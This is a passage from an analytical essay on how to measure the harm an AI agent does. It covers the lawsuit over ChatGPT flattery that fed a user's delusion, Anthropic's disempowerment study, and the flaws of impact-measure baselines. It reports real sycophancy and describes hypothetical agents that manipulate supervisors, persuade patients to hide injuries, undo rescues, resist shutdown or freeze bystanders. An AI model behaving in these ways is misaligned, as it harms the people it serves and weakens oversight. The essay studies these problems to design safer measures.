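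Brooks's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT's flattery and its memory of earlier conversations drew him, a man with no history of mental illness, into a crisis that damaged his finances, career and relationships (Tech Justice Law Project, *Amended Complaint*, 2025). The complaint cites an analysis of one long conversation, in which OpenAI's safety tools flagged 83 per cent of more than 200 messages for validating Brooks too much. Canadian Lawyer's *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI* reported that OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it trains ChatGPT to recognize distress and guide people towards real-world support. In February 2026 the suit joined a group of coordinated cases in California, according to Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, found no court that had held a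 chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026.

The transcript is good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, whatever a court decides about liability, so the case is suitable for comparing the measures. The comparison also needs some invented numbers. Suppose Brooks had eight goals. During the delusion he would fail at two of them, keeping up with his work and staying close to his family. Afterwards he regains both but has lost his good name among professional contacts. An ordinary day is worth 1 point to him, and each of the 60 days after the collapse is worth 0.5. The default for counterfactual harm is 81 ordinary days.

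| Measure | Day 21, still deluded | Day 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability or AUP, chatbot's options only | no penalty | no penalty |
| Channel capacity | no loss | 0.19 bits lost |
| Goal-attainment power | 0.42 bits lost | 0.19 bits lost |
| Counterfactual harm, by how the days felt | 0 points | 25.8 points |
| Counterfactual harm, with delusion bad in itself | 14.7 points | 44.7 points |

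The chatbot could write the same things on the last day as on the first, so measures of its own options show no change. AUP might do better if its auxiliary goals reached beyond the conversation. Brooks was sending emails that ChatGPT had drafted, which let the system act in the outside world, and the version of AUP that penalizes gains would penalize that. The penalty would reflect the system's influence over Brooks, and it would be just as large if the tasks he carried out had been sensible.

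Channel capacity does not register the harm of the three weeks, because Brooks could have closed the laptop and gone back to work at any time. Goal-attainment power does fall during the delusion. But it rises on the day the delusion ends, which Brooks described as "totally devastating", because Brooks gets two goals back and loses one.

The power figures also assume an accurate model of the world. A machine that treated the theory as true would have credited Brooks with new goals, such as licensing the discovery or building the levitation machine that ChatGPT proposed. Eight such goals would have raised his power from 3 bits to 4, so the machine would have recorded the worst three weeks of the conversation as a large gain.

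### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

A single transcript cannot show how common such episodes are. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for milder and more severe versions in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. The researchers work at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group.

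On their definition, a conversation disempowers someone to the extent that it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own or their actions less in line with their values. They say this concerns "outcomes, not capacities". In their example, someone who cares about a forest asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it, and the draft misstates their position. The person could still have written their own comment, but the AI's draft does not express what they value. An ability score would not change in this case, so the study measures something the power view leaves out.

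A smaller model first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. Because a transcript seldom reveals someone's real values, the ratings mostly concern the potential for disempowerment, such as when Claude confirms a delusion. Over 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one step of a human's. This is a lenient test on such a short scale, since a rating of "moderate" passes even when a person would rate the conversation "severe".

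Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer but still appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those on software.

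Sharma and colleagues also found signs that people had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million. Some had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018 per cent, people had taken actions that did not fit their values. Many had sent a message that Claude drafted and regretted it at once, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never go back to the chatbot to say so.

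Ability scores would treat these cases unevenly. A person whose relationship ends after they send a scripted message can no longer reach any goal that depended on the partner, while someone whose relationship survives an equally false message loses nothing, even if the words still seem like someone else's. The study also describes people who consult Claude compulsively, even asking whether to shower or eat first. Their scores would stay high as long as Claude kept answering.

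The study is limited as evidence about harm. It counts conversations rather than people, covers one product in one week, and includes no clinical assessments. It also cannot show what people would have believed without Claude. Many of those with persecution stories already had suspicions and asked Claude to confirm them. Some would have found confirmation on a forum or from a friend, so 0.048 per cent is not a rate of counterfactual harm, even if every rating is correct.

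### What a state of mind is worth

The counterfactual formula can in principle count all of these injuries, including the minute of terror and the false news of a death, if the utility function gives them a value. But it is hard to find a scale for states of mind, and the two rows for counterfactual harm in the table show how much the result depends on that scale.

The row based on how the days felt uses 1.2 points for each deluded day, on the assumption that the excitement of discovery made it worth that much. On day 21 Brooks is therefore 4.2 points better off than he would have been without the delusion, so under the formula he has not been harmed. In the other row, a deluded day is worth only 0.3 points, however pleasant, because Brooks was wrong about his own life. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a false belief that never feels bad can make someone's life go worse, and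 anyone who applies the formula to a delusion has to take a side.

The choice also determines which chatbot harmed Brooks. Gemini's truthful answer led to 60 bad days worth 30 points in total, while another 60 days of excitement would have been worth 72. If the default is that the delusion continues and only feelings count, Gemini harmed him by 42 points. If a deluded day is instead worth 0.3 points, the truthful answer left him 12 points better off. An agent that avoided harm as measured by feelings alone would have kept the delusion going.

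Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to the average conversation. A utility function learned from such ratings would count many of these conversations as benefits. Even a model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes ranked the more disempowering reply higher.

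Clinical judgement is a more independent standard, and the law already relies on it when requiring a diagnosis of psychological damage. But experts can disagree about the same person. Stanford psychiatrist Nina Vasan read hundreds of pages of the transcript for the investigation that DT Next reprinted and saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. She also pointed to Brooks's cannabis use as a possible factor, which he disputes. His therapist, who first saw him in July, after the delusion had ended, did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. A machine would have to make the same judgement during the conversation, from text alone. ChatGPT identified Brooks's distress only after the delusion had ended and he had told it how bad he felt.

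Regret is another possible guide, and Sharma and colleagues used it as a sign that an action had not fitted someone's values. It works for the scripted messages but fails for delusions, since most people who had acted on distorted beliefs still held them. The student who gave up surgery may not regret anything either, because she now judges her life by the goals the tutor left her with. A counterfactual measure that takes its utilities from her present preferences would count her as better off.

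One could instead use the preferences a person had before the agent influenced them. Before May 2025, Brooks would presumably have wanted someone to tell him if he ever fell for an imaginary theory, even if it meant two miserable months. This seems the best available standard for a short episode in an adult's life. It is much less useful for a child who grows up with an AI tutor, or for someone who has talked to the same assistant every day for ten years, because they may have had no settled preferences before the AI began to influence them.

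## Harm compared with what

Whether Gemini harmed Allan Brooks by telling him the truth depends on what would otherwise have happened to him. Every measure of harm needs such a comparison. The counterfactual formula uses a default action, and impact penalties use a baseline: the starting state, inaction from the start, or stepwise inaction, which leaves out only the latest action. With any of these baselines, the penalty fails to count some injuries and gives the agent a reason to cause others.

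### Five test cases

Krakovna and colleagues designed grid worlds to expose these faults. In 2019 Daniel Filan collected similar cases from several writers and described how a well-behaved agent should act in each. The table shows which baselines lead an agent to misbehave in five of these cases. The sushi and vase results come from experiments, and the rest come from working out what each baseline rewards.

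| Case | Bad behaviour | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person eating sushi | Takes the food away | fail | pass | pass |
| Vase on a conveyor belt | Rescues the vase, then puts it back | pass | fail | pass |
| Unfinished nuclear plant | Leaves out the safety features | pass | pass | fail |
| Car painted pink | Tricks the owner into not noticing | fail | fail | pass |
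| Supervisor with a drastic request | Manipulates the supervisor | fail | fail | disputed |

### Resisting other people's choices

In the sushi level, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it arrives. The agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal square, and it can do so equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. With the starting state as the baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt. Eating the sushi is an irreversible change from the starting state, so the agent would be penalized for it even though the person ate it. Both inaction baselines removed this incentive, because the person would also have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

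*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal test for this fault, called interference. The test removes the reward for the task and keeps only the part meant to prevent side effects. If any policy then earns more than the baseline policy, the agent has an incentive to interfere.

"Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" tests a method that rewards an agent for still being able to reach possible future goals. Suppose there are two states, sushi uneaten and sushi eaten, and the first becomes the second unless the agent steps in. With a discount factor of 0.99, stepping in earns the agent more reward unless a future goal is at least 100 times as likely to require the eaten state as the uneaten one. The paper's remedy is to reward the agent only for goals that would also be achievable under the baseline policy. When a neural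 network estimated the values, this reduced interference from 0.64 times per episode to 0.05. The paper proves that the remedy removes the incentive to interfere only for environments without randomness.

A starting-state baseline counts changes people make to their own lives as damage. A care robot that used it would have a reason to stop the man it looks after from getting a tattoo. If he had a broken leg when the robot arrived, the robot would also have a reason to keep the bone from healing. But because the robot would be penalized if he fell downstairs by himself, it would have a reason to catch him that neither inaction baseline provides.

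### Letting people die and undoing rescues

A cleaning robot that watches a man drown gets no penalty under an inaction baseline, because the world is as it would have been without the robot. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues accept this kind of result. The baseline represents what happens by default, which may be neither safe nor good, and they do not count the bad outcomes of doing nothing as side effects because the agent did not cause them. This rule is sensible for measuring an agent's effects, but if it were used to define harm, a nurse who stood by while a patient choked would have done no harm. It also leaves out the part of Asimov's first law about inaction.

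The verdict also depends on what "doing nothing" means. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which the AI never starts, while later authors usually imagine an agent that is present but idle. If a hospital had never switched on its care robot, it might have put a nurse on the ward who would have saved the choking patient. The robot's failure to help therefore leaves the patient worse off than in that world, but no worse off than in a world where the robot stands idle at the bedside. Armstrong and Levinstein note the related complication that people would probably just try again if the start signal failed.

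An inaction baseline can even lead an agent to rescue a person and then kill them. In the vase level, a vase on a belt will fall off the end and break unless the agent takes it off, which earns a reward of 50. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Agents using discounted relative reachability collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, a behavior called offsetting. Agents using undiscounted relative reachability did not do this when the measure counted only losses, because taking the vase off was reversible and so brought no penalty to offset.

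Suppose a robot earns 50 points for pulling a drowning man out of a pool, but loses 1 point at each later step where the world differs from the baseline, which is what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. If it rescues the man and he stays alive for the next 100 steps, it loses 100 points, because he would have been dead in the baseline, and its total is −50. Doing nothing totals 0. Rescuing him and pushing him back in after one step totals 49, the highest of the three. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, imagined a medical version in which an AI cures cancer but keeps death rates where they would have been without the cure.

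Krakovna proposed a remedy in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (posted as Vika, 2020). The designer rewards every state in which the task remains accomplished, so the robot keeps receiving reward as long as the man is alive. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to ignore damage after the task is complete. Second, many tasks have no distinct point of completion. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward has a reason to resist being switched off.

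Krakovna also suggested restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward, so that the comparison would begin with the man already out of the water. Lindner and colleagues would use a causal graph to separate consequences of the goal, which the agent must leave alone, from other effects, which it may undo. The robot could then mop up the puddles from the rescue but could not put the man back in the water. Lindner and colleagues do not yet know how to extend this method to tasks without a single goal.

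### Leaving damage to run its course

The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting by judging each action once, when the agent takes it, but this makes delayed effects hard to handle. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, then by the time the vase hits the ground, the baseline already includes a broken vase, so the agent receives no penalty for it. The usual solution is to predict what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing, and compare that with what would happen if it had not acted. The penalty for the broken vase then applies as soon as the agent lets go, but it is the same whether or not the agent later catches the vase.

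Krakovna's post shows how this could kill someone. A self-driving car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and once it is moving, doing nothing will carry it through a red light and into a pedestrian. The car is penalized for the predicted death when it accelerates. As it approaches the light, the death is already the default outcome, so hitting the pedestrian adds no further penalty. Suppose the penalty for the predicted death is 30 points, arriving earns 50 and each step of delay loses 1. After accelerating, the car can earn 50 by driving on or 48 by waiting two steps, so it drives on. An inaction baseline compares the outcome with one in which the car never set off and the pedestrian is alive, so the car has a reason to brake.

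The stepwise baseline fails in the same way in the nuclear plant example. An agent has built most of a plant that will soon start running, but it has not yet added the safety features. If it stops now, the plant will release dangerous radiation. Because the baseline already includes the release, the penalty gives the agent no reason to prevent it, and a measure that penalizes gains as well as losses would penalize the agent for adding the safety features. The result is worst when the agent discovers the danger late, because it is then never penalized for causing it. For example, the penalty would give a robot no reason to fetch the antidote after learning that it gave a patient the wrong drug an hour ago.

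Cases like these led Krakovna and three of her co-authors to change their advice. The 2019 version of "Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability" favoured the stepwise baseline because it avoids both interference and offsetting. Their 2020 paper, "Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks", recommends comparing with inaction from the start because that baseline reliably penalizes delayed damage.

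### When doing nothing causes a crash

Both inaction baselines depend on the assumption that an idle agent is harmless. That is reasonable for a cleaning robot, but a car that does nothing on a winding road crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a driving agent would then receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since a crash would have spilled it anyway. Nor would it receive one for bruising a passenger whom the crash would have bruised. Starting the comparison earlier does not always help because, as Lindner and colleagues note, the car is already moving in the starting state if the agent takes over from a human driver.

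Whether the measure counts gains makes a large difference. Suppose that after a crash the car could reach none of ten states. If it drives on safely, it can reach all ten, and if it drives on but throws a passenger against the door, it can reach nine. With the crash as the baseline, a measure that counts only losses gives both drives a penalty of 0. A measure that also counts gains gives the safe drive a penalty of 1.0, the injurious drive 0.9, and the crash 0.

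Predictions that assume an idle agent cause problems for any action that needs a follow-up. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that jumps but cannot plan its landing, because the prediction assumes it does nothing once it is in the air. Similarly, a surgical robot's first cut would look fatal, because the prediction leaves the patient open on the table. After the cut, the patient's death would be the default, so the penalty would give the robot no reason to close the wound.

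In the discussion of Krakovna's post, one reader suggested comparing each outcome with the present state instead. Braking is a small change for everyone and a death is a large one, so the car would stop for the pedestrian. Turner replied that such an agent would have a strong incentive to avoid shutdown, because it is running now and stopping would be a large change.

### Concealment and manipulation

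Suppose an agent's task is to paint a car pink. When the owner sees the car, they will exclaim over the colour and post about it online, which changes many computers and many people's memories. These changes count as side effects whether the baseline is the starting state or what would have happened without the agent, so under either baseline the agent can reduce its penalty by tricking the owner into not noticing the colour. The stepwise baseline gives it no such reason, because once the car is pink, the owner will be surprised even if the agent does nothing more.

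The same incentive could lead an agent to hide an injury. Suppose a care robot bruises a patient's arm while lifting her. In the inaction baseline there is no bruise, no call to her daughter and no visit from a doctor. The robot cannot remove the bruise, but it can prevent the call and the visit by persuading her to keep quiet. The measure would record a smaller impact, although the patient is worse off for not having seen a doctor.

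In the supervisor case, an agent receives one task a day. One evening it predicts that tomorrow's task will probably be drastic, such as starting an ice age. It can wait, or it can manipulate the supervisor into requesting a minor task instead, such as setting the table. Filan first wrote that every published method he knew of would fail this test in its default form. He later conceded that stepwise methods might pass, because they often assume that the agent will be idle tomorrow whatever it does tonight, so the comparison includes no ice age either way. An agent that plans ahead could still gain by changing the request tonight if both tasks earn the same reward but the drastic one brings heavier penalties tomorrow.

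Many people make large, irreversible decisions about their own lives. Suppose a woman plans to ask her AI assistant tomorrow to arrange for her to donate a kidney to her brother. An agent penalised for its impact has a reason to talk her out of it tonight. Filan thought that whether an agent should manipulate its supervisor might depend on whether the designers trusted the supervisor or the impact measure more. He also noted an argument that manipulation is justified when an agent serves many users, none of whom should be able to make drastic changes. That argument is hard to apply to the kidney donation, since the decision is hers to make.

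### Effects that pass through other people

In *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, Turner illustrated the general problem by asking when an agent can truly say that it did not start a forest fire. The agent might light the fire itself, persuade someone to light it, predictably but unintentionally provoke someone into lighting it, or set off a long chain of events that ends in a fire. In each case, there would have been no fire if the agent had acted differently.

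An agent penalized for all of these has a reason to control everyone who might start a fire. Turner calls such an agent clingy, because it stops other people, as well as itself, from having effects. Turner's solution, in its simplest form, is to compare the agent's plan with a world in which the agent does nothing and people still behave as if they had seen it carry out the plan. Their responses then appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out. But this lets the agent avoid any penalty by getting people to do its damage for it.

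Suppose an assistant tells a man that his business partner has cheated him, and the man breaks the partner's nose. The assistant may have told the truth because the man asked, or lied to get the partner out of the way. If the assistant is held responsible for everything that follows, the injury counts against it in both cases, which gives it a reason to withhold the truth. If it is not held responsible for anything people choose to do, the injury counts in neither case, so it can lie without penalty.

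The formula of Richens and colleagues allows both verdicts, because total harm includes effects that come through the man's reaction and direct harm excludes them. They cite psychological research in which people were more inclined to attribute harm to an agent that caused it directly. But a chatbot can injure people only through what they read and do, so excluding every effect that comes through human choices would leave out almost everything that happened to Brooks.

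Separating acceptable influence from manipulation would help. Heitzig and Potham attempt this with a penalty on false beliefs, but even a penalty on every kind of lie would miss a threat that the machine means to carry out, because the victim's belief is true. Turner doubted that anyone could distinguish forcing a person at gunpoint to break a vase from merely acting before they decide to break it, without judging which kinds of influence are acceptable. One commenter was less worried about clinginess because keeping people from acting is itself a large effect on them, so penalizing an agent for human reactions might teach it to avoid undue influence. This reply works only if the baseline contains people acting freely and the measure gives their freedom enough weight.

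Small influences can also add up. Armstrong and Levinstein would excuse an AI whose breakfast happened to swing an election. Filan was less sure, because an agent that is allowed to tip many close decisions could gain a lot of control over outcomes.

### Defaults set by experts and by custom

A designer could replace inaction as the baseline with a policy that experts consider safe. For the car, Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road, though they find this hard to define independently of the task. Lindner and colleagues warn that writing a safe policy takes time and is not always possible. Turner suggested training a simpler policy to represent what should normally happen and measuring changes from it.

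This would be an improvement for driving, because nearly everyone agrees that a car should stay on the road and stop for pedestrians. The passenger's bruises would no longer be excused by comparison with a crash, and running the red light would count as a departure from the default. The machine still would not need to know what each person values.

The approach becomes less convincing when following the default hurts someone. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes a medicine that causes a rare allergic reaction far worse than the patient's original illness. If the default is to follow clinical guidelines and the doctor did so, the actual and default actions are the same, so the harm under the counterfactual formula is zero. Beckers and colleagues avoid this result by comparing the patient's condition with a default level of utility. Comparing the doctor's action with an expert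 policy can show that the doctor was not at fault, but it does not show that the medicine did no harm.

A default based on custom also keeps whatever is wrong with the custom. Suppose a hospital has long given too little pain relief to patients who do not speak the local language. An AI trained to treat normal practice as the baseline could continue this without counting it as harm, and giving those patients enough pain relief would count as a deviation. Using good practice as the baseline instead solves the problem, but somebody then has to decide what good practice is.

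The designer still has to choose a default. Richens and colleagues note that a designer could instead take the largest harm found under any possible default, but they reject this for all the examples they examined. Under that rule, Alice would count as harming Bob by keeping her own golf clubs, because one possible default is that she gives them away.

Beckers and colleagues see having to choose a default as an advantage, because it shows what people disagree about. In one of their examples, an AI system is better overall than human doctors at finding brain tumours but misses an operable one, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what a human doctor would probably have found. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes under that policy. The two sides can disagree about whether the system harmed the patient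 even if they agree on every medical fact. A court can settle the question afterwards, but a designer who wants the system to avoid harm must decide beforehand what each patient is owed.

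## Whose loss counts

After choosing a default to compare a person's condition with, a designer still has to choose whose condition to compare. AUP and relative reachability measure the machine's own options. A household robot or an office assistant usually affects several people at once, and it may work for only one of them.

### A locked door

Suppose a cleaning robot shares a flat with a man who keeps walking across the wet floor. It waits until he goes into the study and then locks the door from outside. The robot has the only key and can unlock the door in one step.

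AUP compares turning the key with doing nothing. Suppose the robot has ten auxiliary goals, each five steps away and worth 1 point on arrival, with a discount factor of 0.99. One is inside the study, and the lock puts it six steps away. The attainable utility for that goal falls from 0.951 to 0.941, while the other nine stay the same. Divided by the total for all ten goals, the change is 0.001. If keeping the man off the floor adds 0.01 to the robot's reward, the penalty outweighs that gain only at a weight above 10. An agent in the grid worlds would stop finishing its task at a far lower weight.

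The man could attain eight goals before he was locked in the study, where he can attain only two. His goal-attainment power falls from 3 bits to 1 and stays at 1 until the robot lets him out. With a stepwise baseline, the robot receives no penalty for leaving the door locked, because doing nothing also leaves it locked. Opening the door reduces its reward by another 0.001.

If the robot dropped the key down a drain, it could no longer achieve the goal in the study, and the penalty would be 0.1, a hundred times as large. AUP therefore gives the robot a reason to keep the key, which helps the man somewhat, but hardly any reason to leave the door open. Adding an auxiliary goal such as "the man is in the kitchen" would change little, since the robot could still achieve it at any time by letting him out.

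### Adding other people to the reward

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define negative side effects by what they do to the agency of others in the same environment. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, brought this idea to reinforcement learning. Their agent acts first, and other people use the same space once it has finished. In its last step, which ends in state s′, the agent receives

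α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Here r₁ is the agent's ordinary reward, the only part it receives before the last step. Each V is a value function, which gives the total reward someone can expect from s′ onward, and P(V) is the probability that that function is the right one. The functions may belong to different people or represent different guesses about one person. Alamdari and colleagues call the weights α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients".

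They tested this reward in a simulated kitchen, where a person cooks after the agent. They compared it with a version of Krakovna and colleagues' future-task method, in which the agent considers how well it could do the next person's task itself. The table shows how the agent's behaviour changed the number of steps the next person needed.

| Scenario | Ordinary reward | Agent's own abilities | Next person's abilities |
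|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | cannot finish | no change | no change |
| Peanut | cannot finish | cannot finish | no change |
| Salt | cannot finish | 1 more | no change |
| Cookies | no change | 2 fewer | 2 fewer |

In the peanut scenario, the agent contaminates the kitchen while cooking, and the next cook has an allergy. Cleaning the kitchen takes one step and disinfecting it takes two. An agent that imagines being the next cook only cleans, because it has no allergy itself. In the salt scenario, a tall agent may leave the shaker on the top shelf, which it can easily reach but a shorter person cannot.

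The considerate agent disinfected the kitchen because the experimenters had given it the next cook's value function, which already reflected the allergy. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with inaccurate value functions might harm people. In the test, the allergy's only effect is that the cook cannot make a meal, so the illness itself does not count.

The locked door shows another gap. If the robot unlocks the study just before it finishes cleaning, the man's prospects from then on are as good as ever, so the robot receives no penalty for the afternoon he spent inside. In the first version of *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) addressed effects on people who are active at the same time as the agent by giving the agent, at every step, a share of the reward it believes they are getting. Their example is an agent that carries a shared tool for its whole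 shift, long after it has stopped needing it. The same remedy would reduce the robot's reward for each step that the man wanted to spend elsewhere, but the robot would have to know what he wanted.

Another variant needs less information because it counts only the tasks that people can still start. For example, five people may need the key to a mail room. The agent can leave it in a nearby room that two of them can enter, another room open to four, or a distant common area open to all five. The agent loses 1 point for each step it takes. With α₂ at 1, it leaves the key where two people can get it, with α₂ at 5 where four can, and with α₂ at 25 where all five can. Each person's access is worth a fifth of α₂, so at 5 the agent will walk at most one extra step to give the fifth person access.

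A designer can also give each person a separate coefficient. In one test, a gardener loses 20 points whenever someone crosses the garden. When the gardener's coefficient is 1, the agent walks around the garden. When it is 10, the agent gives up 50 points to build a fence that keeps out a third person, who then has to take the longer route. The coefficients determine whose interests prevail, and Alamdari and colleagues warn that someone could set them so that the agent deliberately makes a person worse off.

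### Assistants and bystanders

The considerate agent's reward at least includes other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies assistants trained to help one user, with a reward that leaves out everyone else. In one example, a scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team has trouble finding one.

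They define the disempowerment of a bystander as

D = J(reference assistant) − J(trained assistant)

J is the bystander's empowerment summed over an episode, with later steps discounted. If D is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. Yang and colleagues measure how much information people's actions carry about what happens next when people behave as they normally do, whereas Salge and Polani take the maximum over every way people could behave.

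Their theorem concerns actions that raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. If the trained assistant takes such actions often enough that the bystander's losses exceed any gains from its other behaviour, it disempowers the bystander. Suppose it takes 20 more of these actions than the reference assistant, each lowering the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.1 bits, and its other behaviour raises the bystander's empowerment by at most 1.5 bits. The bystander's net loss is then at least 0.5 bits. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, and it cannot show how often assistants behave this way.

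Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds. A user and a bystander walk to goals on a 5-by-5 grid, and when either reaches a goal, a new one appears elsewhere. Walls and boxes block the way, and the assistant can move the boxes. Some assistants learned to maximize the user's empowerment, while others inferred the user's goal and helped with it. The reference assistant acted at random. The table shows the share of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander, with 100 layouts for each set of abilities.

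| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made a significant difference only for the two more capable kinds of assistant. When the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time, the goal-inferring version did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment-maximizing version already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing anyone.

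The percentages count any fall below the random assistant, however small, so an assistant that helped bystanders in as many layouts as it hindered them would score 50 per cent. The layouts are also atypical, because the program that generates them starts the user where boxes can trap the user. A random assistant that can freeze people presumably does so now and then, which lowers the standard of comparison in the last row.

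The reference also determines whether neglect counts. In one layout, a box traps the bystander in a corner at the start. The trained assistant leaves the box alone because the user's goal never appears there. A random assistant sometimes moves the box by accident, so by comparison the trained one has disempowered the bystander. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, the trained one would have caused no loss.

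### Access without choice

Yang and colleagues argue that relative reachability and AUP can miss this kind of loss. Suppose a bystander can choose between two rooms each morning. An assistant then starts unlocking one door at random each morning and keeping the other locked. The bystander still gets into both rooms over a week, so a check that each room remains accessible would detect no loss. But the bystander's choices no longer affect which room they enter, so their empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.

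This objection is sound against measures of what the assistant can reach, since the assistant can open either door. It is weaker against reachability measures in general, because a designer could apply the same formula to the bystander and hold the assistant's behaviour fixed. The reachability of each room would then drop from 1 to 0.5, which the formula would count as a loss.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the claim with a diagram but do not run the rival measures on their grids. Their own empowerment estimates also leave out much of what the argument is about, because they don't account for how the trained assistant would respond to the bystander's next move. They vary the bystander's first move and then let everyone, including the assistant, move at random for two more steps. The assistant's training affects the estimates through where it has already put the boxes.

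Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where helping only the user had disempowered the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's reward also rose, but the user's fell. The sum gave the two people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues see no objective way to decide whether that is right.

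### Adding up power across people

Even an agent that knows each person's interests perfectly may act differently depending on how it combines them. In another of Alamdari and colleagues' tests, an agent decides where to leave a doll that five others will want to play with. If it maximizes the average, it leaves the doll near the majority. If it considers only the worst case, it leaves the doll where the longest walk is as short as possible. If it counts only losses, it returns the doll to where it found it, because leaving it anywhere else would lengthen one person's walk.

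Heitzig and Potham derive their way of combining people from axioms, as they did for the power of one person. If I is each person's power in bits, the total is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I)

The sum runs over everyone, and the parameter ξ (xi) is greater than zero. When ξ is 1, two people with 3 bits of power each have a total of 2. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, the total is 0.91, although they still have 6 bits between them. A robot that maximized this total would therefore try to raise the power of whoever had least.

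One axiom requires that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one always raise the total, as long as the weaker person doesn't end up with more. Another requires that some losses to one person be so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them. Adding an all-powerful person must leave the total unchanged, so that the robot concentrates on people who lack power. The total also must not depend on who anyone is, which rules out extra weight for the robot's owner.

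According to a corollary, if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain to k other people who start with 1 bit each can compensate for taking away one person's last bit, the choice between two options. With ξ at 3, for example, the robot would not take away one person's last bit even if seven others would gain unlimited power.

Heitzig and Potham admit that this may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. But the robot would still take away the person's last choice if enough others gained from it, and raising ξ only increases the number of people needed. With eight others and ξ still at 3, the robot would do so as soon as this gave each of the eight five options instead of two.

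### A total and the people in it

A total of this kind can guide a robot's choices, but it is a poor definition of harm to an individual. Suppose the man in the study shares the flat with a woman who has 3 bits of power. With ξ at 1, locking him in lowers the total from 2 to 0.68, a loss of 1.32. If she were bedridden and had 0 bits, locking him in would lower the total by only 0.42. He loses the same six goals in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from her power.

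The total also depends on who is on the list of people. Suppose one housemate has 3 bits and the other has 1, and the one with 1 bit dies. If the dead person stays on the list with 0 bits, the total falls from 0.68 to −0.17. If the robot drops the dead person from the list, the total rises to 3, and killing them looks like a large improvement. Heitzig and Potham's model avoids this by using a fixed set of people. They expect questions about population ethics, and about who counts as human, to arise when robots operate on a very large scale.

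Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, calculate the harm to each person before combining those harms. If an action caused a bad outcome, the harm is how far the person's actual utility falls below the default level or the utility of the better alternative, whichever is lower. Suppose the default tip is 20 dollars but the customer has only 5. A waiter who gets 1 dollar has lost 4 dollars' worth of utility, because the customer could not have paid him 20.

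Adding these harms together creates new problems. If a death counts as 1,000,000 and a moderate headache as 1, two million headaches add up to more than the death, although each person suffers only a headache. Beckers and colleagues discuss the philosopher Alastair Norcross's claim that most people would consider the death worse than any number of headaches.

Beckers and colleagues also consider a hospital that could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients. Maximizing total utility favours killing him. They take everyone's present state of health as the default, and conclude that killing Billy harms him and that sparing him harms nobody. This works only if the patients' default includes the expected course of their illness. If their default is to stay alive, withholding the organs harms all five under the same formula, and minimizing total harm also favours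 killing Billy.

A further proposal adds a fixed penalty to the sum when some group suffers much more than average. The designer must list the groups in advance, and the list may include every group of up to five people. If a policy does 1 unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a city of 100,000, the average is 0.01. If all the victims live in a neighbourhood of 2,000, the average there is 0.5, and the penalty could apply. A large enough penalty makes the designer choose a policy that doesn't trigger it, if there is one. If every policy triggers the penalty, it doesn't affect the choice, and the designer compares policies only by the sum.

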